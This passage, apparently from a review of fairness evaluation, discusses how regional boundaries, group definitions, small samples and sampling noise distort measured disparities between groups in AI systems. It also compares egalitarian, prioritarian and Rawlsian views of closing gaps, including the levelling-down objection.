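One remedy is to average over many ways of dividing the map. Xie, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness by "Where"*, measure how much a model's performance varies between areas under each division, then average the results. On crop-monitoring data, this made the fairness assessment less sensitive to the boundaries. But the average understates a disparity that shows up on only some maps. Averaging the gaps in the table, for example, would turn 30 points into 15. Areas with little data also have noisy scores, which can make a fair system look uneven.

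Another approach, the *spatial scan statistic*, comes from the study of disease outbreaks. It searches a map for places where the rate of an outcome differs from the rate elsewhere by more than chance would explain. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*, run this search on several grids with different cell sizes and alignments. They note that earlier work on scans gives no principled guidance about which grids to use. In thousands of artificial datasets with planted unfairness, their method was good at detecting that unfairness was present, but how precisely it located the unfairness depended on the grid.

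They also question whether each person belongs to a single region. Their example is a lender that approves 40% of people who regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a particular residential block, and 60% of everyone else. Mapping approvals by home address might not show this gap.

Even with fixed boundaries, an auditor has to decide which regional differences are acceptable. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, simulated cities where they knew which systems were fair. A well-calibrated test would wrongly flag 5% of the fair systems. An audit that treated every regional difference as suspicious, including those caused by local job markets or risks, flagged 15.9% of them, and one that used another city's threshold flagged up to 21.0%. Setting the threshold separately for each city reduced the false-flag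 rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but the audit detected only 22.4% of the unfair systems, down from 27.4%.

Jafta and colleagues want regulators to declare how much regional variation is legitimate before anyone looks at the outcomes, since a limit chosen afterwards could be set to produce any verdict. They say more data can't settle how much is legitimate. A flood insurer has good reason to charge more where it rains heavily, but a lender has no such reason to score people lower for living in a poor neighbourhood.

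### Who decides which groups exist

People have to define language groups, even when the groups seem natural. According to *Variation is the Norm* (Lutgen, Plum and colleagues, 2026), whether linguists call a way of speaking a language or a dialect depends on the criteria they choose. These criteria, which can conflict, include how much the way of speaking differs from its neighbours, whether it has an official spelling, whether schools teach it, and what its speakers think of it.

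Luxembourgish is the main example. Linguists long regarded it as a variety of German, but Luxembourg gave it legal status in 1984 and it is now the national language. If an evaluator counts it as a separate language, it has the same weight as German in a macro average. If the evaluator merges it with German, its roughly 400,000 speakers make up less than 1% of the group, and their results barely affect the score.

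Group labels can also be wrong. Lutgen and colleagues say that much of the text labeled Luxembourgish in two large web collections is actually German, Dutch or French. An evaluator who drew test sentences from those collections would partly be measuring how well a system handles other languages.

Technology companies also define groups. Cunningham, Mensah and colleagues (2026), in *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in Automated Speech Recognition*, argue that a menu of supported languages or a set of accent labels works as a language policy, even if nobody wrote it as one. A product that lists "Portuguese" may work badly for many Brazilians, and the researchers call labels such as "Kenyan English" and "Indian English" coarse.

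Evaluators often use location as a stand-in for accent because it is easier to record, but it can be misleading. In the South African recordings that Beck and colleagues tested, for example, most speakers' primary language was Zulu. The word "geographic" can also mislead, since the categories that Veliche and colleagues call "geographic variation" are income bands.

American health care records often lack patients' race, so analysts commonly estimate it from surnames and addresses. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) examines how these estimates affect measured disparities. The effect depends on whether errors in the estimates are related to the outcomes.

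Suppose an algorithm misses 10% of the sick people in group A and 30% in group B, with 100 sick people in each, and estimated group labels put 20 of the sick people from each group in the other group. If the mislabelled people are typical of their groups, the measured rates are 14% and 26%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If instead the mislabelled members of group B live in richer areas and get better care, so that the algorithm misses only 5% of them, the measured rates are 9% and 31%, and the gap grows to 22 points.

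Wastvedt and colleagues recommend calculating the disparity under a range of assumptions about errors in people's recorded groups, and reporting all the results. They call self-report the gold standard, but people can only pick from the options on the form, and many skip the question. In some countries evaluators can't ask, so disparities there may go unmeasured. *Responsible Benchmarking* cites a French law of 1978 as an example of rules against analysing ethnic minorities.

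### Groups fixed by law

New York City's Local Law 144 is one law that specifies the groups. It bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The city's rules require auditors to report an *impact ratio* for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and every combination of the two. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median. Two sexes and seven racial and ethnic categories make 14 combinations. The law therefore covers the case that Kearns and colleagues worried about, at least for these two attributes.

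Whether a tool passes a fairness test can depend on which groups are compared. The law sets no pass mark, but US employment regulators use a threshold of 0.8 for the ratio of selection rates, known as the *four-fifths rule*. Suppose equal numbers apply from each group, and a tool selects 50% of white men, 46% of white women, 46% of Black men and 34% of Black women. It selects 48% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 0.83. The ratio for race is the same, so the tool passes on both attributes. But the ratio for Black women compared with white men is 0.68. Ghosh and colleagues propose applying the rule to the lowest ratio among all combinations of race and sex, and the tool would then fail.

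Auditors may leave out the impact ratio of any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they explain why and still publish the category's size and selection rate. This rule is meant to avoid ratios based on a handful of people, but a percentage cutoff does that poorly. If a tool screened 100,000 applicants, an auditor may leave out a category of 1,999 people, which is plenty for a reliable rate. If it screened 500, the auditor must include a category of ten.

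The legal categories are also broad. All Asian applicants of one sex form a single group, though Movva and colleagues found large differences among Asian patients. The categories don't include accent or first language, so an audit could miss that a tool for scoring spoken interviews misinterprets speech in some accents.

### Checking many groups at once

An auditor can search a very large family of groups rather than choose a few. Kearns and colleagues call this *subgroup auditing*. The auditor picks the protected attributes and a class of simple rules for combining them, then looks for the rule that defines the group treated most differently from the population as a whole. Combinations of just 20 yes-or-no attributes define over a million groups.

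Checking each group in turn would take too long, so Kearns and colleagues turn the search into a prediction problem. The auditor tries to predict the program's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If a rule predicts them better than always guessing the more common decision, the auditor can use it to find a group with an unusual approval rate. In the opening example, the rule "Black man or white woman" predicts every decision correctly.

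Under standard assumptions in computer science, provably no efficient method can find an unfair group in every case where one exists, even when quite simple rules define the groups. Ordinary machine-learning methods often work in practice, but when they find no unfair group, there may still be one.

Kearns and colleagues also train models to be fair across these groups by repeatedly finding the most unfairly treated group and adjusting the model in response. They tested this on records of 1,994 US communities with 18 protected attributes, such as the percentage of residents from each racial group. The resulting model predicted violent crime more accurately than a trivial predictor, and its false positive rates were approximately equal across all the groups they could define with a weighted sum of the attributes.

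The number of people needed for a subgroup audit grows with the number of attributes, not with the much larger number of groups. This is possible because the method multiplies the difference between a group's rate and the overall rate by the group's share of the population, which gives small groups little weight. In the opening example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their approval rate is 50 points below average, so the result is 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.125. For a group that makes up 1% of the population and is 30 points below average, the result is 0.003, the same as for a group of 30% that is one point below. Detecting a value of 0.003 instead of 0.03 takes roughly a hundred times as many people. An audit with a loose tolerance can therefore pass a system that serves a small minority very badly.

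According to Kearns and colleagues, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues independently proposed *multicalibration*, a counterpart for risk scores. A score is *calibrated* if about 20% of the people it rates at 20% risk have the outcome, and likewise for every other value. Multicalibration requires this within every group in a large family. Suppose a hospital's score rates equal numbers of Indian and Chinese patients at 20%, and the true rates are 25% and 15%. The score is calibrated for Asian patients as a whole but not for either group, so the hospital should raise its prediction for the Indian patients and lower it for the Chinese patients. Unlike demographic parity, multicalibration doesn't require equal rates of positive decisions, so it suits cases where the groups differ in risk.

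Checking the predictions for every group at every level of risk takes more data. In the Boston study, patients recorded as "Central American" made 780 visits, which would put 78 in each of ten equal risk bands. About 3% of all visits led to a return within three days. At that rate, each band would have two or three returns, too few to tell whether the predictions are right.

Both methods partly answer the objection that groups are arbitrary. A developer can't pass by choosing two convenient attributes, and an auditor doesn't have to guess which combination will fare worst. But someone still has to choose the attributes and the class of rules that define groups. Kearns and colleagues explain that this class has to be limited, because if any set of people could count as a group, every imperfect system would be unfair to the group of people it gets wrong.

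The search also can't find groups defined by information nobody collected. Fair-Speech records speakers' ethnicity and income but not whether they have Parkinson's disease, which makes speech harder to recognise. An audit of that dataset therefore can't show how well a recogniser works for people with Parkinson's, however many combinations it checks.

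## How much of a measured gap is sampling noise?

Dividing a test set into finer groups leaves fewer cases in each, so each group's score depends more on chance. Even if a system serves every group equally well, some groups will score higher than others by chance. The max-min gap subtracts the lowest group score from the highest, so it will almost always be above zero.

### Gaps under equal service

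Sabadin and colleagues simulated a system with a true error rate of 10% for every variety. They ran 20,000 simulated tests for each test size and number of varieties. These are the average gaps between the best and worst varieties, in percentage points:

| Varieties | 50 cases each | 100 cases each | 200 cases each | 400 cases each | 800 cases each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
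| 5 | 9.7 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 15.5 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

A normal approximation reproduces these figures closely. If every variety has true error rate p and n cases, the measured rates have a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 3 points for p = 10% and n = 100. The expected distance between the highest and lowest of K draws from a normal distribution is 1.13 standard errors for K = 2, 2.33 for K = 5, 3.08 for K = 10 and 3.73 for K = 20. The expected gap among ten varieties is therefore 3.08 × 3 = 9.2 points. With 400 cases each, the standard error is 1.5 points and the expected gap is 4.6.

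The gap due to sampling noise grows with the number of varieties because more draws make an extreme one more likely. It shrinks slowly as the test gets larger, since halving it takes four times as many cases. Noise also makes the worst-group score look worse than it is. If ten varieties each have a true error rate of 10% and are tested on 100 cases each, the worst measured error rate will be about 14.6% on average.

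### Why the other summaries are too high as well

Sampling noise inflates every measure of disparity that Lum and colleagues examined. They distinguish a group's measured score, Y_k, from its true score, μ_k, which is the score the group would get on an unlimited test. They assume that each Y_k equals μ_k on average.

Sampling noise makes the measured gap between the best and worst groups too large on average. The truly best group's measured score is correct on average, and the highest measured score is at least that high, so the expected highest measured score is at least the true highest. By the same reasoning, the expected lowest measured score is at most the true lowest.

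Sampling noise can inflate the mean absolute deviation. If a group's true score equals the overall mean, its true deviation is zero, but noise in either direction makes its measured deviation positive. More generally, the average of an absolute value is never smaller than the absolute value of the average (a case of Jensen's inequality).

For the variance, the size of the bias has an exact formula. Let σ_k² be the sampling variance of Y_k, and assume that the groups' errors are independent. The expected value of Y_k² is μ_k² + σ_k², and the expected value of Ȳ² is μ̄² + Σσ_k²/K². The sum of squared deviations equals ΣY_k² − KȲ², so its expected value is

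Σ(μ_k − μ̄)² + Σσ_k² − Σσ_k²/K = Σ(μ_k − μ̄)² + ((K − 1)/K) × Σσ_k²

Dividing by K − 1 gives

expected variance of Y = variance of μ + (1/K) × Σσ_k²

The bias is the average sampling variance of the groups. Lum and colleagues' *corrected* estimator subtracts an estimate of it, using Y_k(1 − Y_k)/n_k for each group. If the result is negative, they set it to zero. William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers who combine results from many studies have used it for decades.

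The correction can change the ranking of systems. In the earlier example with four groups of 700, 200, 80 and 20 users, system A had a variance of 227.7, B had 27.7 and C, which scored 70 for everyone, had 0. If the developer measured those accuracies on about one request per user, the sampling variances for system B are 1.9, 7.4, 20.0 and 100.8, with an average of 32.5. This is more than B's variance, so its corrected variance is zero, the same as C's. A's variance falls only to 193. The group of 20 contributes most of the correction for each system.

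Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. All six measures they tested were too high, and the bias increased with the number of groups. An evaluator who compared 15 age bands with 40 languages could therefore conclude that a model is less fair by language than by age when the true variation is the same. This pattern may not hold when group sizes differ, because a few very unequal groups can produce more bias than many equal ones.

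The correction also fails for groups of one person. The score is then either 0 or 1, so Y(1 − Y) is zero, and the formula estimates zero noise for the noisiest possible score. This matters for the census data that Lum and colleagues use, where many combinations of race and ten-year age band contain a single person.

Some base metrics aren't correct on average in small groups, which breaks the assumption behind the correction. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) examines how sample size biases common classification metrics. F1 is a simple example. Suppose a filter catches 80% of abusive messages and never flags a harmless one. Its F1 is 0.89 in a large group. In a group with one abusive message, F1 is 1 if the filter catches it and 0 if it doesn't, so it averages 0.80.

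### Why an ordinary bootstrap interval fails

Evaluators often use the *bootstrap* to put an interval around a statistic. They draw cases at random from each group's data, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the original size. They recompute the statistic on that sample, repeat both steps many times, and report the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

This interval works badly for the max-min gap. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten varieties and found that the interval never contained the true gap when that gap was zero. When the true gap was 10 points, the interval contained it in only 64% to 76% of runs instead of the intended 95%.

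One reason is that a maximum minus a minimum can't be negative, so the interval sits entirely above zero. The other is that the measured scores are already more spread out than the true ones, and resampling spreads them further. With ten equally served varieties and 100 cases each, the measured gap averages 9.2 points, but the gap in the resampled data averages about √2 times that, or 13 points.

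Lum and colleagues found the same problem with the variance, even after the correction. A resampled score has a variance of

2μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n²

This variance is nearly double that of the original score, so subtracting the noise once isn't enough. The *double-corrected* estimator subtracts the larger amount from each bootstrap result, using the resampled score in place of μ.

They tested the three versions on 100 simulated groups with 5,000 people in total. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. True accuracy was either 80% for every group or evenly spread from 10% to 90%. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true variance over 1,000 runs:

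| True accuracy | Group sizes | Uncorrected | Corrected | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

They then trained an income classifier on 70% of the 48,842 records in the Adult census data and tested it on the rest, where it was 87.3% accurate. The test data had five racial groups and eight age groups of very unequal size. White people made up 86% of the test data, American Indian and Eskimo people 0.9%, and the oldest age group 0.1%, or about 15 people.

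The true positive rate here is the share of people earning over $50,000 whom the model correctly identified. The uncorrected intervals for the disparity in this rate excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor relying on them would have reported clear disparities. The double-corrected intervals included zero. This doesn't show that the model served every group equally, because the rate is calculated only from the high earners in each group, and some groups had very few.

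### A permutation baseline

A *permutation test* compares the measured gap with the gaps that chance alone would produce. Sabadin and colleagues recommend it for comparing language varieties:

1. Calculate the gap between the best and worst varieties.
2. Pool all the outcomes (right or wrong) and deal them out again at random, giving each variety the same number of cases as before.
3. Calculate the gap in the shuffled data.
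4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Average the shuffled gaps. This is the gap to expect under equal service, and the measured gap minus this average is the excess.
6. Count how often a shuffled gap is at least as large as the measured one. That share is the p-value.

Suppose ten varieties have 100 cases each, and the system makes 5 errors on the best variety, 17 on the worst and 100 in total. The measured gap is 12 points, and the gap expected from sampling noise alone is about 9.2, which leaves an excess of 2.8. Roughly 15% of shuffles would produce a gap of 12 points or more, so these data are weak evidence of unequal service. The gap would have to be about 14 points to be significant at the 5% level.

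Sampling noise alone can produce a large gap. PolyGuard, one of the moderation models described earlier, wrongly flagged harmless messages at rates that differed by up to 12.3 percentage points between languages, but the gap expected from noise alone was 12.6 points.

Shuffling can mislead when groups differ in more than their average. Suppose two accents have the same average WER, but speakers of the less common one vary much more. Shuffling mixes the two sets of speakers, so the shuffled data understate the noise in the small group and the test raises too many false alarms. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020) describes a two-group version that *studentises* the difference, dividing it by its estimated standard error in the real data and in every shuffle.

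### How many cases, and how many people

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system has a 10% error rate on all but one language variety, an evaluator needs about 200 cases per variety to have an 80% chance of detecting an error rate 10 points higher on the remaining one. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 800 per variety. These numbers are nearly the same for 5, 10 or 20 varieties. They apply separately to each kind of error, so testing ten varieties for both false alarms and misses takes about 4,000 cases to detect a 10-point gap and 16,000 to detect a 5-point gap.

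The calculation assumes that test cases are independent, but in real tests they often aren't. In the eleven-language moderation test, the 140 or so hateful messages per language came from only about 20 templates, and a model that fails on one message will probably fail on others from the same template. Shuffling whole templates instead of single messages raised the expected gap by a factor of about 1.7.

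In speech recognition, the equivalent of a template is a speaker. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* recommends calculating each speaker's WER first and then averaging over speakers, so that a talkative person doesn't dominate the group. The number of speakers needed per group is

n = 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² ÷ δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, σ is the standard deviation of WER between speakers, and the two z values set the significance level and the power (the chance of detecting a real difference). For a 10-point difference, a standard deviation of 15 points, 95% confidence and 80% power, the paper gives about 35 speakers. This matches a two-sided test, where the z values are 1.96 and 0.84. The one-sided test that the paper describes would need about 28. A 5-point difference would take four times as many.

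Longer recordings barely help, because they make each speaker's WER more precise but don't reduce the differences between speakers. If ten groups have ten speakers each, the standard error of each group's WER is at least 15 ÷ √10 = 4.7 points. The expected gap is then about 14.6 points even if the system serves every group equally well and every speaker records for hours. An evaluator who treats thousands of utterances as independent would consider such a gap highly significant.

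The same paper removes speakers whose WER is more than three standard deviations from the average, because a few had an average WER above 100%. This reduces noise but can remove the people whom a recogniser serves worst. Publishing the result with and without these speakers would show how much removing them changes it.

### Noise and real differences in finer groupings

As shown earlier, splitting groups can't shrink the max-min gap of a metric such as accuracy. When the gap grows, part of the increase is noise. Suppose a system has a true error rate of 10% in every group and is tested on 1,000 cases. In the simulations above, dividing the same cases among 5 groups gives an average gap of 4.9 percentage points. The average gap rises to 9.2 points with 10 groups and 15.5 with 20.

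To find out whether a finer grouping reveals real differences, an evaluator can shuffle outcomes only within the coarser groups. Suppose a system has an error rate of 10% in one language and 16% in another, a gap of 6 points, with 500 cases in each. If the evaluator splits each language into five varieties of 100 cases, the gap between the best and worst varieties will average about 14 points even if the true error rate is the same for all varieties of a language.

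Shuffling only among varieties of the same language keeps the difference between the languages in place and gives a baseline gap of about 14 points. Shuffling across everything removes that difference and gives a baseline of about 10, which would make the varieties seem to differ by more than chance. With the baseline of 14, a measured gap of 14 is no evidence that varieties of the same language differ, but a gap of 25 would be.

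### Testing dozens or thousands of groups

An auditor may also want to know which groups the system treats unfairly. Testing 40 groups separately at the 5% level would produce two false flags on average, even if the system were perfectly fair. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead limits the expected share of flags that are false. A standard way to do this is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For 40 groups and a limit of 5%, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with a threshold of 0.125%, the second with 0.25%, and so on. The auditor then flags the group with the last p-value at or below its threshold, along with every group before it.

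Some groups are too small for any test to flag. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how many refusals a group must receive before the disparity is statistically significant. In a group of ten, at least six people must be refused if the system refuses 30% of people overall, and at least nine if it refuses half. If it refuses 90%, a group whose members are all refused must have at least 35 people. Ferrara and colleagues use a standard large-sample test when every relevant count is at least 30 and a Bayesian method otherwise. They prefer this to a fixed threshold for the gap, which treats a group of 10 like one of 10,000. When a group is too small to flag, the lack of a significant result is little evidence of how the system treats its members.

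With thousands of groups, the largest deviation becomes impractical to test. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that for K groups of equal size, the number of random samples needed to tell a largest deviation of zero from one of at least ε grows in proportion to K/ε². They propose testing the *conditional value-at-risk* instead, the measure from finance described earlier. With equal weights and a parameter α of 0.9, it averages the deviations of the worst tenth of the groups. With α set to 1 − 1/K, it equals the largest deviation.

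The test doesn't need an accurate score for every group. If a system is right for a share μ of a group, it is right for both of two randomly chosen members with probability μ², so pairs of members give an estimate of μ² that noise doesn't inflate. Combining these estimates across groups gives an estimate of the variance between groups. The true variance is always at least (1 − α) times the square of the conditional value-at-risk, and the test reports a disparity when the estimated variance reaches (1 − α)ε²/2.

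For fixed α and ε, the number of samples needed grows at most with the square root of the number of groups. If the auditor can choose whom to sample, that number need not grow at all, because the auditor can pick groups at random and test two people from each. In one simulation with 1,024 equal groups, a fifth of the groups received favourable decisions 5% of the time and the rest 50%. This method detected the disparity almost perfectly with 100 samples from about 50 groups.

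The method is much less useful for finding one badly served group. If 999 of 1,000 equally sized groups score 90 and the other scores 40, the largest deviation is about 50 points, but the average deviation among the worst tenth is only about half a point. Monteiro Paes and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can overlook rare groups. The measure also works only for yes-or-no outcomes, so it doesn't apply directly to WER.

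They also calculated limits on the number of groups for an auditor who has 50,000 random samples and wants to detect a disparity of 0.1. Beyond about 200,000 groups, no test of the largest deviation can do much better than guessing. For conditional value-at-risk with α = 0.9, the limit is about 39 million groups. A reliable audit would have to stay well below these limits.

### What to do with the small groups

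Even large test sets often contain small groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) used a test set of 5,000 patients with diabetes, drawn from hospital records. It included 2,689 women, 620 women over 80, and only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Nearly half of the 32 combinations of age, sex and race had fewer than 25 patients.

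Dropping small groups makes the measured gap less noisy, but a system can then fail their members without affecting the result. Merging the groups into "other" keeps their members in the data, but the merged score may not describe any of the groups, since good service for one can cancel out bad service for another.

*Shrinkage* keeps each group but moves its score towards the average, and moves the noisiest scores furthest. One version, called empirical Bayes, uses

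estimate = average + τ² ÷ (τ² + σ_k²) × (measured score − average)

where τ² is the variance of the true scores between groups and σ_k² is the sampling variance of the group's score. Suppose the average accuracy is 90%, τ is 5 points and a group of 20 people scores 60%. Its sampling variance is about 90 × 10 ÷ 20 = 45, so the weight is 25 ÷ 70 = 0.36 and the estimate is 79%. For a group of 700, the weight is 0.95 and the estimate is 61%.

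Herlihy and colleagues' own method, structured regression, also borrows information from related groups. Its estimate for Hispanic women over 80 draws on results for other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It also includes a separate term for each combination of groups, so the estimate can depart from those patterns. A penalty keeps these terms small unless the data support larger ones, and the method sets the penalty's strength by testing predictions on held-out data.

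One study used 73,988 hospital admissions as the ground truth, drew 20 test sets of 5,000, and compared estimation methods on six base metrics. Structured regression and two kinds of shrinkage were much more accurate than scoring each group separately, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Structured regression also gave confidence intervals up to 20% narrower that still contained the true value about as often as they should.

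That is strong evidence for using these methods to estimate the scores of small groups in general, but weaker evidence for using them to find the worst-served group, because estimates that are accurate on average can still be far off for one group. If the group of 20 in the example really gets 60% accuracy, shrinkage removes almost two thirds of its shortfall from the estimate.

Shrunken scores are also a poor basis for a summary metric. Suppose every group in the example had 20 people. The true scores would have a standard deviation of 5 points, the measured scores about 8.4 and the shrunken scores about 3. A gap calculated from the measured scores would be too large on average, and one calculated from the shrunken scores would be too small. The corrected variance and the permutation baseline are better for summarizing gaps.

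An evaluator can publish a group's measured score with the number of people and an interval. With the Wilson method, which Sabadin and colleagues recommend, 12 correct answers out of 20 give a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. If the average is 90%, even the top of that interval is well below it, so the evaluator has good reason to collect more data from this group before dropping it or merging it with others.

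## Is a smaller gap an improvement if no group does better?

Once there is good evidence that a gap is real, someone has to decide what would count as fixing it. In the earlier example with four groups, system B scores 84, 82, 80 and 72, and system C scores 70 for every group. Replacing B with C would close the gap but lower every group's score. That is an improvement only if equality is valuable even when it benefits nobody, which philosophers have debated for decades.

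### What each metric values

The common summary metrics fit different views about how benefits should be shared. System A, which scores 92, 90, 88 and 60, completes the comparison:

| View | What makes one outcome better | Closest metric | Choice among A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | A larger total of benefits | Pooled average | A |
| Strict egalitarian | More equality | Max-min gap | C |
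| Prioritarian | More benefits, with gains for the worse-off counting extra | A weighted average | A or B, depending on the weights |
| Rawls's difference principle | A better position for the worst-off | Worst-group score | B |

The philosopher John Rawls's difference principle holds that inequalities are just only if they work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, and gave equal liberties and fair opportunity priority over it. Applying it to a speech recogniser's error rates is a loose analogy.

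The least advantaged in Rawls's theory are also people, whereas the worst-group score is a group's average, which can rise while the worst-served individuals in the group do worse. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) objects that advocates of the worst-group approach do not explain why it should apply to groups at all.

Prioritarianism is easy to confuse with egalitarianism. A prioritarian gives extra weight to a group that scores 60 because 60 is low, and would do so even if every other group also scored 60, whereas an egalitarian objects to the group's score because others score 90.

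### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit named the *levelling-down objection* to the view that inequality is bad in itself. If that view is right, making the better-off worse off is an improvement in at least one respect, even if it helps nobody. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, give an example drawn from Parfit's work, in which a government equalises access to public housing by abolishing it. Many people find it hard to see what would be good about that, often because they think an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone.

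Most egalitarians reply that they also value things other than equality, such as greater benefits for people. These *pluralists* can say that abolishing public housing is better in one way but much worse overall.

The reply works only if equality has limited weight. Suppose a pluralist evaluator takes the macro average and deducts half a point for every point of the gap. A gets 82.5 − 16 = 66.5, B gets 79.5 − 6 = 73.5 and C gets 70, so B scores highest. If the evaluator deducts more than about 0.8 points per point of the gap, C scores highest, although every group does better under B.

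Egalitarians can also argue that equality has good effects that a score misses, since inequality can breed stigma and servility. Levelling down sometimes worsens these harms and sometimes reduces them, and Mittelstadt and colleagues discuss an example of each. The city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools rather than let Black and white residents swim together. Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a dispute over same-sex marriage. Both treated everyone alike, but the county's step was a temporary tactic for extending marriage to same-sex couples.

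### Does Rawls support narrowing gaps?

In SD-QA, the spoken-question dataset, Faisal and colleagues cite Rawls to justify narrowing the gap between unequal accuracies, but his difference principle doesn't support this. Replacing B with C narrows the gap from 12 points to zero but violates the principle, because the worst-off group's accuracy falls from 72 to 70.

In their illustration, Faisal and colleagues compare two systems with the same average across two language varieties. They prefer the more equal system, even though one variety does worse under it. Because the averages are equal, the other variety must gain exactly as much as the first loses. A Rawlsian would also prefer this system, but because the worse-served variety gains. The metrics Faisal and colleagues go on to use, such as the standard deviation and the max-min gap, would also reward a system that narrowed the gap without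 any gain for that variety.

The wording is close to that of *How Linguistically Fair Are Multilingual Pre-Trained Language Models?* (Choudhury and Deshpande, 2021), which Faisal and colleagues cite. Choudhury and Deshpande also write about narrowing gaps, but their formal condition is stricter because the worse-served language has to gain. Given two models whose scores differ on only two languages, they prefer the one that scores higher on the worse-served language and lower on the better-served one, as long as the two languages don't swap places.

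The condition sets no limit on how much a higher-scoring group can lose in exchange for a lower-scoring group's gain. Suppose a model scores 60, 90, 90 and 90 on four languages. Raising the lowest score to 60.3 while cutting one of the others to 61 counts as an improvement. Two more steps like this lead to 60.9, 61, 61 and 61, so the condition ranks these scores above the original ones. Combined with a few other requirements, including that a model better in every language is better overall, the condition implies choosing the model whose lowest language score is highest.

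*Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence* (Rust and Søgaard, 2023) credits Choudhury and Deshpande with the term *linguistic fairness* and defines it as zero variance in a model's losses across languages. Choudhury and Deshpande had argued against that meaning, warning that insisting on equal accuracy could lead developers to pick a worse model. Rust and Søgaard point out that a model giving random answers satisfies their definition.

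### From the average to the worst-off in one formula

Economists have a formula that runs from the utilitarian view to the Rawlsian one. The *isoelastic welfare function* is

W = mean of Y^(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − ε)

where Y stands for the groups' scores and ε (epsilon) sets how much extra a gain counts when it goes to someone worse off. At ε = 1 the formula becomes the mean of the logarithms of the scores.

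W is hard to read, so the economist Anthony Atkinson converted it back to the original units. The *equally distributed equivalent* is the score that would be just as good, by this formula, if every group had it:

E = (mean of Y^(1 − ε))^(1/(1 − ε))

At ε = 0 this is the ordinary average, at ε = 1 the geometric mean, and at ε = 2 the harmonic mean. As ε grows without limit, E approaches the lowest score. For system A at ε = 2, E is 4 ÷ (1/92 + 1/90 + 1/88 + 1/60) = 80.0. These are the values with each group counted once:

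| ε | A | B | C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.5 | 79.5 | 70 | A |
| 1 | 81.3 | 79.4 | 70 | A |
| 2 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 70 | A |
| 3 | 78.5 | 79.1 | 70 | B |
| No limit | 60 | 72 | 70 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at about ε = 2.6. At that value, a one-point gain for a group scoring 60 counts about 2.9 times as much as one for a group scoring 90. An evaluator should choose A if that ratio seems too high and B if it seems too low.

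C never comes first, because every group does better under B, and any gain for any group raises E. C overtakes A at about ε = 9.4, when the formula gives nearly all the weight to A's worst-served group. No value of ε represents a preference for strict equality, so strict equality isn't an extreme version of concern for the worst-off.

Group weights matter as much as ε. If the groups are weighted by size (700, 200, 80 and 20 users), the choice between A and B flips at about ε = 12 instead of 2.6, because the group that A serves badly has only 2% of the weight.

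The *Atkinson index* is 1 − E ÷ average, the share of the average that could be given up for perfect equality without lowering welfare. At ε = 3 it is 0.048 for A, 0.005 for B and 0 for C. It ranks systems in the same order as the generalized entropy index with α = 1 − ε, and both always favour C. E is the average multiplied by 1 minus the Atkinson index, so it can't be recovered if an evaluator reports only the index.

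Like the entropy index, the formula works poorly when a group scores zero. If ε is 1 or more, one such group makes E zero.

### Do fairness methods level down?

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that much of the field is strictly egalitarian by default. Developers measure the gap, train or adjust the system to close it, and don't check which groups gained.

They trace the problem to how developers combine parity with accuracy. A rule that two groups must have the same recall doesn't specify what that recall should be, so a developer usually picks the level that reduces accuracy least. Changing a decision reduces accuracy least when the model is unsure about it. Both groups have such cases, so the method changes some decisions in favour of the disadvantaged group and others against the advantaged group.

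Suppose a program catches 90 of 100 future lung cancers among white patients and 70 of 100 among Black patients. Equalising recall at 80% would catch ten more cancers among Black patients and miss ten more among white patients. Mittelstadt and colleagues propose a *minimum rate* instead. Requiring a recall of at least 80% for every group would catch the same ten extra cancers without missing any more among white patients. A gap of ten points would remain, and more healthy people would get unnecessary follow-up.

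This alternative is harder to defend when a clinic has a fixed number of scans, because each scan given to one group is unavailable to the others. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes unavoidable losses caused by limited resources from unnecessary losses caused by fairness methods.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example three times on census data, equalising a different rate each time. Every run raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. They concede that these results alone don't show whether the losses were necessary.

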